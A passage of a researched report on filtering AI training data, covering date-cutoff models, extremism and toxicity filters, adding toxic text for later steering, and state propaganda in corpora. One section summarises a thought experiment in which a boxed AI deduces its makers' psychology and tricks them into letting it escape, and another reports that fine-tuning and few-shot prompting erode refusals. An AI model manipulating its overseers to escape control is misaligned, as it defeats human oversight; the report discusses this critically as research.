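Other findings show how limited this ability can be. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Larger models may do better, particularly if they reason at length before answering, but a system that misses such a simple inference won't reliably reconstruct a whole subject from hints.

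Both successful experiments also depended on what the model already knew. It had learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to use the distances to connect a code number to a familiar city. A model trained on a corpus with no mention of Paris might work out that there is a city at that location, but it couldn't infer the city's name or the existence of the Eiffel Tower. It is still unknown whether scattered traces could teach a model a new concept. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the broader question of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

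### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers have tried to withhold all text written after a certain year from a model's training data. This is a useful test of filtering because a date is much easier to define than a subject, and a leak is easy to recognise. If a model with a 1930 cutoff mentions the atomic bomb, later text has got into its training data.

Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B from scratch on historical text, with cutoffs including 1913, 1929 and 1946. The 1913 model is meant to have no knowledge of the First World War. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text published before 1931.

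The talkie team used a classifier to find anachronisms, but later facts still got through. An earlier version learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the released model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Later facts can get in when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when a scan of an old book includes an introduction written decades later. Post-training also contaminated the model. The team built example conversations from period sources such as etiquette manuals, but then had a modern language model judge the answers, and one version ended up writing in the style of internet lists.

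Excluding text written after a certain date doesn't have to make a model much less capable. In 2025, He, Lv and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text up to a later year than the last, so that economists could test forecasts without hindsight. In a simulated trading exercise based on financial news, these models did about as well as a much larger Llama model trained without such a limit.

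For the dispute about human-society data, the leaks are more informative than the successes. A careful team with an unambiguous rule couldn't keep knowledge of a world war out of a model with 13 billion parameters. But we can't learn from date-limited models what happens when a system lacks a model of humans, because a corpus that ends in 1930 is full of strikes, tariffs, divorces and confidence tricks.

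Models trained only on text from before a certain date may eventually help measure how much a system can infer beyond its data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and checking whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. It would be hard to keep all later material out of the training data, and a single misdated physics lecture could reveal the theory.

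### The limiting case

In his essay "That Alien Message" (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim. He wrote that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though not necessarily preferring it to Newton's theory.

Most of the essay is a story about people in a world of very high average intelligence who discover that their universe is a simulation, run by beings in a larger universe who think far more slowly. The people receive occasional images from outside and have years to study each one. They work out the physics of the larger universe, then the psychology of its inhabitants, and eventually trick the inhabitants into building what the people need to escape. Yudkowsky argues that a boxed AI might be in the position of these people, and its makers in that of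 the slow beings.

If he is right, filtering could at best delay a powerful enough system. But the story assumes that its people extract nearly all the information in the evidence, have enormous amounts of time to think about each observation, and want to know who is outside. Training a language model to predict text may produce none of these conditions, and the best measured results, such as identifying Paris from a list of distances, fall far short of what the story's people can infer.

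The claim about the apple also depends on physical laws being simple. In one standard formalisation of the argument, a theory that takes n bits to write down starts with a probability of about 2^−n, so a reasoner needs about n bits of evidence to take it seriously. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits each, has about 7.4 million bits. But a bit helps the reasoner choose between two theories only if they predict it differently, and Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same picture of an apple. The reasoner would therefore have to think of relativity mainly because it is simple. Most facts about people aren't simple in that sense; for example, no law of nature implies that the peak fare in Santiago rose by 30 pesos in 2019.

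Information theory shows that nothing a system computes from everything it has observed can contain more information about a fact than those observations do. If the observations have no connection with the fact, intelligence doesn't help, so a developer can withhold the Santiago fare by removing every trace of it.

General human traits could be harder to filter out, because they affect almost everything people produce. People tire, skim long documents and give up on slow tasks, and a corpus could show this through the length of its paragraphs and the places where programmers stopped testing their code. A very capable system might infer such traits from text that never mentions them, though no experiment has shown this. The transit engineers' planner could then lack the data on wages and fares it needed for a good timetable, yet still have worked out that an inspector is unlikely to read page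 400 of a long report.

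## What can filtering for extremism and abuse achieve?

Few people would object if developers removed human-society data in which people abuse each other or recruit for violent causes. Like dangerous biology, this writing makes up a small part of a web corpus, so filtering it out would leave most of the text. But detecting extremism requires judging what a writer is trying to do, whereas a biology filter can look for technical terms.

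### The same words for different purposes

Suppose a white-supremacist group publishes a tract claiming that immigrants are replacing the nation and that violence against them is self-defence. A prosecutor reads parts of it aloud in court, and the transcript goes online. A historian quotes it at length to explain where the idea came from. A survivor of an attack recalls the attacker shouting a line from the tract. A blocklist would flag all four documents because they contain the same slogans. A classifier would do better but still make mistakes.

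Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are extremist, and a filter catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 8,500 extremist documents and 9,900 harmless ones, and leaves 1,500 extremist ones. The filter classifies 98.9% of documents correctly, yet more than half of what it removes is harmless, because harmless documents outnumber extremist ones 99 to 1.

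Most of the 1% of harmless documents that the filter deletes will be about extremism, because recipes and football reports don't look extremist. Losing the same number at random would hardly matter. If the corpus contains 20,000 court records, histories, testimonies and news reports about extremism, and nearly all the false alarms come from these, the filter deletes about half of them. The ratio of these documents to extremist ones still rises, from two to one to nearly seven to one, but the model has only about half as many of them to teach it what extremists do and why other people condemn it.

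### How much extremist text is in a corpus

Most research on these filters concerns toxicity (roughly, insults, slurs, threats and other abuse) rather than extremism specifically. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) is an exception. It estimates how much extremist text is in Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus compiled for earlier Olmo models. The researchers asked four language models whether each document in a random sample of 200,000 met a definition of extremism. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document the models had flagged. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 of the documents flagged in both checks.

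They tried three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance in order to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. J.M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, defines it as the belief that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid, who studies terrorism, lists traits such as being fanatical, intolerant and antidemocratic.

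The choice of model changed the number of flagged documents more than the choice of definition did. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition and 195 under the British one, and 153 were flagged under both. The older Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 under Berger's definition, but GPT-4o mini accepted only 286 of them.

Even after both checks, Mattheis judged only 10 of the 30 documents to be extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news reports. Four more were political arguments from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, which Mattheis couldn't classify without knowing the local context. Most of the other six were violent or fiercely partisan without being extremist, and one presented extreme ideas in a mild form that might make them seem normal. None of the 30 was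 jihadist propaganda, perhaps because online platforms remove it under laws against terrorist organisations.

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hate speech. Dolma has around five billion documents apart from code, so that rate would mean 2.5 million such documents. The researchers instead say hundreds of thousands, to allow for overcounting. But they had no good way to find documents that the language models had missed, so they treat the estimate as a lower bound.

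If one in 2,000 documents were extremist, the filter in the earlier example would do much worse. In a million documents, it would remove 425 extremist ones and 9,995 harmless ones, or about 24 harmless documents for each extremist one. To remove only one harmless document for each extremist one, it would have to wrongly flag about 0.04% of harmless documents instead of 1%.

Blocking whole websites wouldn't solve the problem either. The extremist and hateful documents that Mattheis identified all came from different sites, and many were comments on message boards or on sites with general information. One came from an archive of leaked extremist chats. The media group Unicorn Riot published the chats to expose the people who wrote them, but a corpus that stores only the text loses that context.

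### What existing filters remove

The best-known example of crude filtering is C4, a corpus that Google researchers released in 2019. They made it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that this filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The list includes the word "sex", for example, so the filter could remove a health page for gay teenagers as well as pornography.

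In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested the C4 list and six other filters on samples of Common Crawl. They counted how often each filter removed mentions of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people they classed as post-colonial, by country of birth or minority background, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men.

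A developer may want some of this filtering, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed by the harmful-text filters was pornographic actor. The method also covers only people well known enough to have a database entry, so it can't measure how filtering affects ordinary people's writing.

The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A widely used profanity checker flagged only about 36% of the sentences flagged by Dolma's hate-speech classifier. A second word list, meant for hate speech, most often matched "slave" and "married to", so it could flag a history of slavery or a wedding announcement.

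Many developers use quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. A filter trained to prefer pages like Wikipedia's removed about 15% of the mentions but kept roughly nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. This makes sense, since a well-written tract can look like an encyclopedia article.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data. They found that developers became more open about filtering for a few years after 2021, then mostly went back to generic descriptions or none. Outsiders therefore can't check most current filters for errors of this kind.

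In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to build a filter that separates promoting harm from discussing it. For each of five kinds of harm, such as sexual content or hate and violence, they label a page as safe, topical (neutral or critical discussion of the subject) or toxic (promoting the harm). GPT-4o labelled three million pages following detailed instructions, and the researchers used a selection of these to train HarmFormer, a small classifier that can process about 1,024 tokens at a time.

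A classifier's precision is the share of flagged pages that really are toxic, and its recall is the share of toxic pages that it flags. Across all five harms, HarmFormer had a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%. For sexual content, the figures were 92% and 88%. For hate and violence, they were only 59% and 44%, so HarmFormer missed more than half of the toxic pages in that category. It did little better on what the researchers call ideological harm, which includes political radicalisation and conspiracy theories, with 64% precision and 57% recall. Most of its false alarms were pages that simply reported an incident.

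Even these figures may overstate performance. GPT-4o labelled the test pages, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which made many mistakes. On 491 pages labelled by two human experts, it found 61% of the toxic pages on hate and violence, with a precision of 73%. The researchers had also discarded most of the safe pages before training and testing. A raw corpus has many more safe pages, so there are more chances for false alarms.

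Distinguishing topical pages from toxic ones matters because topical pages are far more common. In FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, Mendu and colleagues classed 0.3% of pages as toxic for hate and violence, and 3.5% as topical. If a filter mistook one in twelve topical pages for toxic ones, it would discard about as many useful pages as there are toxic pages in the corpus.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

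Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether adding toxic text to the training data could make a model easier to correct afterwards.

Their reasoning starts from how a model represents concepts. A language model handles text as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

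max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

where each v is a direction with length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for blunt speech. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also push it 8 units away from bluntness. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units.

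The researchers first trained tiny models on artificial sequences, where the models had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled with other features, and the gap closed as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on filtered data will have a concept of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts, so developers can't suppress it without damaging something else.

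They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using C4 as the clean text and posts from the Politically Incorrect board of the anonymous forum 4chan as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added 4chan posts to raise their share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice.

They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a text is toxic. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The increase in the number of heads with very accurate probes was more useful, because the correction method acts only on the heads whose probes are most accurate.

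That method, called inference-time intervention or steering, shifts the activity of 30 of the model's 384 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The next table compares the model trained without 4chan data with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective API, an automatic rating tool. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts likely to draw toxic continuations. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

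| Steering | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but weak steering made it much less toxic than the clean model and barely reduced its ability to predict text.

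Stronger steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model. At the strongest setting, the 4chan model's loss rose by 0.61, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by nearly half. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering (a loss of 2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88), because their losses are similar. The 4chan model is then far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is therefore less general than it appears from the most striking results.

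Adding more toxic text stopped helping at about 10%. Beyond that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary post-training. When they trained the models on pairs of answers in which one is better, a 10% share of 4chan text lowered the final ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5 and more than halved the score on RealToxicityPrompts. The lowest ToxiGen score with this method came at 15%. When they trained the models on example conversations, the 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen score by less than two points. The researchers don't present 10% as a general rule, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

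These results are weaker evidence against filtering than they may seem. The clean model was trained on C4, and Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic, so the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot. It also varied only the amount of 4chan data, so it can't show whether equally informal but harmless forum posts would have helped too. And the benefit depends on someone applying steering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch it off, and would then have the more toxic of the two models.

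The 4chan board contains plenty of extremist writing, but the tests measured abusive language. A calm essay arguing that an ethnic minority should lose the right to vote might get a low toxicity score.

### Rewriting the text instead

Maini and colleagues also found that removing harmful text can make a model less safe, but they drew a different lesson. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of those pages. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals despite having nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often each model then complied with a harmful request.

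| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same pages | 20.0% |

The refusals are invented dialogues in which one speaker asks for help with something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The moral lessons present the same reasoning in article form. The researchers also inserted a warning marker throughout harmful passages. When the model later wrote an answer, a program repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker. This lowered the rate to 8.4%. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which suggests that learning the association early mattered.

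The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% counts against simply removing harmful text. Maini and colleagues think that training only on the safest pages gave the model no examples of harmful material, so it didn't learn how to respond to it. The later improvements came from adding explanations and examples of refusal, so they don't show that a model needs the original harmful text. In Li's experiment, by contrast, the models were trained on raw abuse and benefited from it once someone corrected them.

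Rewriting a document avoids the choice between keeping and deleting it, but the new version can understate what happened. In the rewritten page about the Duluth lynchings, the parent blames racism and a failure to understand or respect anyone unlike oneself, which is a mild way to describe a mob killing three men. A model trained on billions of such sentences might refuse harmful requests more reliably but understand hatred less well. Maini and colleagues tested general ability with benchmarks such as science and mathematics questions, which wouldn't measure that loss of understanding.

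### Does filtering suit knowledge better than propensities?

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to explain why their biology filter worked so well when filters for harmful text had disappointed, so they attacked two of Maini's models, one filtered and one unfiltered, in several ways. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers. It was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content, protected both models. The researchers warn that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

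They explain this with the hypothesis mentioned earlier, that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. Facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, but hostility isn't confined to one. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and it can learn contempt from novels, divorce forums and everyday arguments. Compliance is even easier to acquire, because post-training teaches an assistant to do what people ask, and a harmful request has the same form as a harmless one.

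Good evidence supports the first half of the hypothesis. The biology and medicine filters described earlier left clear gaps in the models' knowledge, and in the biology experiment those gaps persisted through a lot of further training.

The second half is less well supported as O'Brien and colleagues state it. Leaving out 4chan did change a propensity in Li's experiment, lowering the uncorrected score from 49.5 to 41.4 on one set of prompts and from 46.1 to 31.2 on the other. A developer who releases a model without post-training would therefore do better to leave the forum out. But filtering did not make good behaviour last or bad behaviour easier to correct. It also left most of the toxicity in place, as the hypothesis would predict.

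The tests of refusal are harder to interpret because they measured whether a model would help with a harmful request. Filtering out hateful text gives little reason to expect refusals, since a model can explain how to commit fraud without using hateful language. The tests show that training on a filtered corpus doesn't make a model refuse such requests, but they didn't measure whether it makes the model less hateful.

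The comparison between knowledge and propensity also relies on different experiments. Maini's models were a quarter the size of the biology models, and the researchers fine-tuned them on a few thousand short examples instead of a large collection of scientific papers. A better test would remove extremist documents from one model's corpus, then measure what it could recall about extremist movements and how readily it took their side. For now, the hypothesis is a reasonable reading of scattered results, and the researchers offer it as speculation.

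If it is roughly right, filtering would have a mixed effect on extremism, which involves both knowledge and propensities. Manifestos, slogans and number codes are knowledge, and they come from a small share of documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis worry that models memorise such texts and repeat them to users, including children. A filter could make this less likely, but if it caught 85% of the 2.5 million such documents they estimate are in Dolma, 375,000 would remain, and many copies of a famous manifesto may be among them. The willingness to despise a group of people is a propensity, and removing the manifestos probably wouldn't remove it.

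Filtering out the knowledge would also make a model less able to recognize extremism. A website's moderators might want a model to recognize a neo-Nazi number code in a username, and a model that had never come across the code couldn't do this. It could learn the code from a historian's article as well as from a recruiting tract, but the developer would need a filter that removed the tract and kept the article. HarmFormer performed worst on hate and violence, where that distinction matters most.

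## Can propaganda be filtered out, and who decides what it is?

Extremist tracts often contain slogans and slurs that a filter can look for, whereas state propaganda usually reads like ordinary news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies on whether such text affects what AI models tell people. The paper uses the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or selects, because people often use "propaganda" simply to discredit media they oppose.

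Five of the six studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers articles to print. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### How state media reaches a model

The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, a public corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents. They found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, that shared long runs of wording with the state articles. The share was much higher in documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, from 3.3% to 24% depending on the subject, but not in documents about football or the weather. The matching documents, which include copies of the state articles, outnumber original Chinese Wikipedia pages by 41 to one. The ratio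 is 12 to one when copied Wikipedia text is also counted.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state phrases therefore probably appeared many times in the training data, though the test can't show whether they came from a party newspaper or from a copy on someone's blog.

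The third study is the only one that changed a model's training text and measured the effect. The researchers took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then tested each version on 144 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. For example, the original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that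 China is a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it is an autocracy.

This result is evidence of a causal effect, at least for Llama 2 trained this way. But the model was trained on the state articles last, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. If a company scattered the same articles among trillions of other tokens, the effect might be much smaller.

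Researchers have to test commercial models from the outside. Because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, Waight and colleagues expected answers about China to be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both shown in the same language so that nobody could tell which language the question had been asked in. They rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China. With AI models as the judges, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In the fifth study, the pattern also appeared with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites.

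These comparisons show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. People writing in Chinese might describe their country more warmly than people writing in English do, even if no official told them to. The training experiment makes state media a more likely cause, because scripted news shifted Llama 2 further than ordinary Chinese text did.

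The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Norway. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish, and it didn't appear when they used the same languages to ask about the United States or China. But this is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much people write online in their language.

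The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024 because peer review took almost a year and a half, the researchers explain in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority). They have since repeated the main tests on newer models, and one of them, Solomon Messing, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. Two years of improvements and safety training have evidently not removed the pattern.

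### Why propaganda is harder to filter than abuse

Filters for abuse or false statements can miss propaganda. A report that a party congress has opened successfully contains no insults or threats, so an abuse filter would leave it in, and a fact-checker might too, because the congress probably did open. Propaganda often works by selecting which facts to report. For example, sanctions against Russia raised costs for European companies. An article can list those costs accurately but leave out the war, and so support the Kremlin's claim that the sanctions mainly hurt Europe.

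In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and programs can recognise this kind of support. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages on 20 claims common in Russian state media. Trained coders judged that about 18% of the pages supported the claim they had come up for. The first two coders disagreed on about 5% of pages for concrete claims, such as that the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology, but on 25% for the claim that the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions. When a third coder settled a disagreement, they usually decided that the page mentioned the claim without endorsing it. Smaller language models also mistook mentions for endorsements. The best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73. A model would get this score if it found 73% of the supporting pages and was wrong about 27% of the pages it flagged.

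Abuse is usually visible in the text itself, but whether a text is propaganda often depends on where it came from, and copying removes that information. Only 12% of the documents in the CulturaX dataset that matched state articles came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the Chinese web.

Quotations spread in a similar way. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference of quotation propagation* estimates how often one outlet uses a quotation because another used it first. When a Russian outlet used a quotation after state-controlled Russian media had, the state-controlled media caused it to do so 24.2% of the time on average. The figure was 24.7% for Echo of Moscow, an independent radio station that the authorities took off the air in 2022. A filter that deleted every state outlet would have kept the station's reports,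 including their quotations from officials.

Governments also shape a corpus by preventing people from writing things. If a newspaper drops a story about a corrupt governor, the corpus loses a true document without gaining a false one. Filtering can't fix this because it only removes documents.

Official text can also be useful. In a smaller study of childhood vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health institutions influence models through the same route. A developer who removed all text that governments repeat word for word might remove vaccination schedules along with reports on the party congress.

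### Four ways to reduce it

The easiest method is to delete pages from known outlets. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched a database of state media to web addresses and found 118 million pages from those outlets in FineWeb, a family of widely used web corpora. But if only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX come from known sites, deleting those sites would leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents. Tonneau and colleagues also checked their search results against a list of Russian propaganda sites. The list missed most of the pages that supported a Kremlin claim, because many were on mainstream sites.

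Removing state media outlets takes out little English text, since they supplied only 0.19% of the English pages in FineWeb's 2025 text. The loss is far greater in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, so a developer who removed them all would also lose much of what a model could learn about each language.

Another method is to match copied wording, as Waight and colleagues did to find the documents in CulturaX. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measured how many two documents shared. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity is

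s / √(m × n),

where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Suppose a 600-word web page copies a 100-word passage from a 300-word state article. The two have 596 and 296 sequences and share 96, which gives 0.23, a match. If the page has 1,200 words and copies the same passage, the score is 0.16 and the passage gets through. Rewording also defeats the method, because replacing every fifth word leaves no shared sequences at all.

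Matching finds copies of state text wherever they appear, which a list of outlets can't do, but it also flags foreign newspaper articles that quote a speech at length to criticise it. It also requires the original texts. Researchers spent years tracing the Chinese scripts, and most countries have no comparable collection. The *Nature* study tested matching as a way to find state text but didn't train a model on what would remain after removing it.

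Instead of deleting a source, a developer can lower its weight, either by sampling it less often or by multiplying its loss by a number below one. Suppose that 24 of every 100 documents about party congresses repeat state wording, which is close to the highest share in CulturaX. At a quarter of the normal weight, they count as 6 documents against 76 others, so their share falls to about 7%. The model can still learn the dates and names in them. But the developer has to find the documents first, and any that the list or the matching method missed keep their full weight. Nobody seems to have tested lower weighting on state media. The Llama experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would work, since a small number of articles had most of the effect, though the model was trained on those articles last, which gave them an advantage.

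The remaining method, adding independent text in the same language, is the only one that addresses what censors kept out. Reaching the same 7% this way would take nearly 230 extra independent documents for every 100 already in the corpus, and many languages don't have that many. Repeating the existing 76 documents two and a half times would bring the state share down to only about 11%.

Text from independent outlets is also becoming harder to get. Among the state-media pages in the English corpus, which include pages from public broadcasters such as the BBC, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the recent jump mainly to independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. Publishers who want payment for their work have good reasons to block these programs, but state outlets want readers more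 than revenue and leave their pages open.

The added text has to be in the right language. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians was the worst at resisting Russian disinformation, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most strongly. The study compared finished models and didn't vary the training text, so it can't show exactly why. But it gives a reason not to assume that a model trained on more Ukrainian text will reject Kremlin claims in every language.

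### A filter that someone used

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde, which filtered propaganda out of the training data. The developers removed web domains on blocklists, including Russian outlets banned under European Union sanctions, but still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. So they used a statistical method to sort documents into 200 groups by the words they tend to share, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

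Tilde's developers reasoned that Russian law had already made the text one-sided, because it doesn't reflect what Russians would say freely. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, and a later law restricts favourable writing about LGBT people.

But sorting by topic can't separate supporters of a government from its critics. A Russian exile's essay against the war uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's defence of it, so the filter may delete both, perhaps along with a memoir of the siege of Leningrad. Russian law had already suppressed one side of the debate on LGBT subjects, and the filter then removed much of what was left. The model can still learn about these subjects from text in other languages, but the developers acknowledge that the filter may have reduced its understanding of Russian society.

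Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because the developers had not tested the finished model for political bias, and training a second model without the filter would have cost too much. They believe they were the first to filter state propaganda from a language model's corpus in this way.

### Who decides what counts

All of these methods except adding text require someone to judge which sources are propaganda, and reasonable people disagree about that. In 2025, the database that Li, Haider and colleagues used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to state-controlled. A developer using its labels to delete every state-controlled outlet would now remove both China's Xinhua news agency and Radio Free Asia, which has reported on the detention of Uyghurs.

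Private lists are just as contested. The Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation, suggests an exclusion list of hostile state sites in its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which is about chatbots that repeat Kremlin claims they find through web searches. In 2022, it named the ten American news sites it considered most likely to spread disinformation, including the *New York Post* and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Critics accused it of punishing opinions it disliked.

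*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that where a company is based affects the text it chooses, the languages it supports and the rules it applies to answers. European sanctions required Tilde to block the banned Russian outlets, but Tilde chose to remove other Russian text on geopolitics. A company in Moscow would have different legal duties and might delete documents that Tilde kept.

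### China's rules for training data

China has gone further than most countries in telling developers what training data may contain. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or split the country. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how these rules extend the country's existing online censorship to language models by making companies restrict politically sensitive content.

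TC260-003, a technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, sets out a procedure for screening training data. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is unlawful or harmful. The developer must repeat the check after collecting the text. For the corpus as a whole, people must inspect at least 4,000 random items and find at least 96% acceptable. Software must then check at least 10% of the corpus and find at least 98% of that portion acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on this document and took effect in November 2025.

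"Unlawful or harmful" includes much that developers elsewhere also remove, such as terrorist propaganda, obscene material and incitement to ethnic hatred. It also includes text that damages the nation's honour, undermines national unity, spreads rumours or defames revolutionary heroes. A historian's account of the famine after the Great Leap Forward could fit several of these categories, depending on who reads it.

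The procedure can let through a lot of unacceptable material and also discard a lot of acceptable material. A corpus of 189 million documents could pass the human inspection even if 4% of it, more than seven million documents, were unacceptable. The 5% rule applies to whole sources, so if 6% of the posts on a discussion forum criticise the government, the developer has to discard the whole forum, including the arguments about football and the recipes. The rule therefore tends to remove places where people disagree, while a party newspaper would pass easily.

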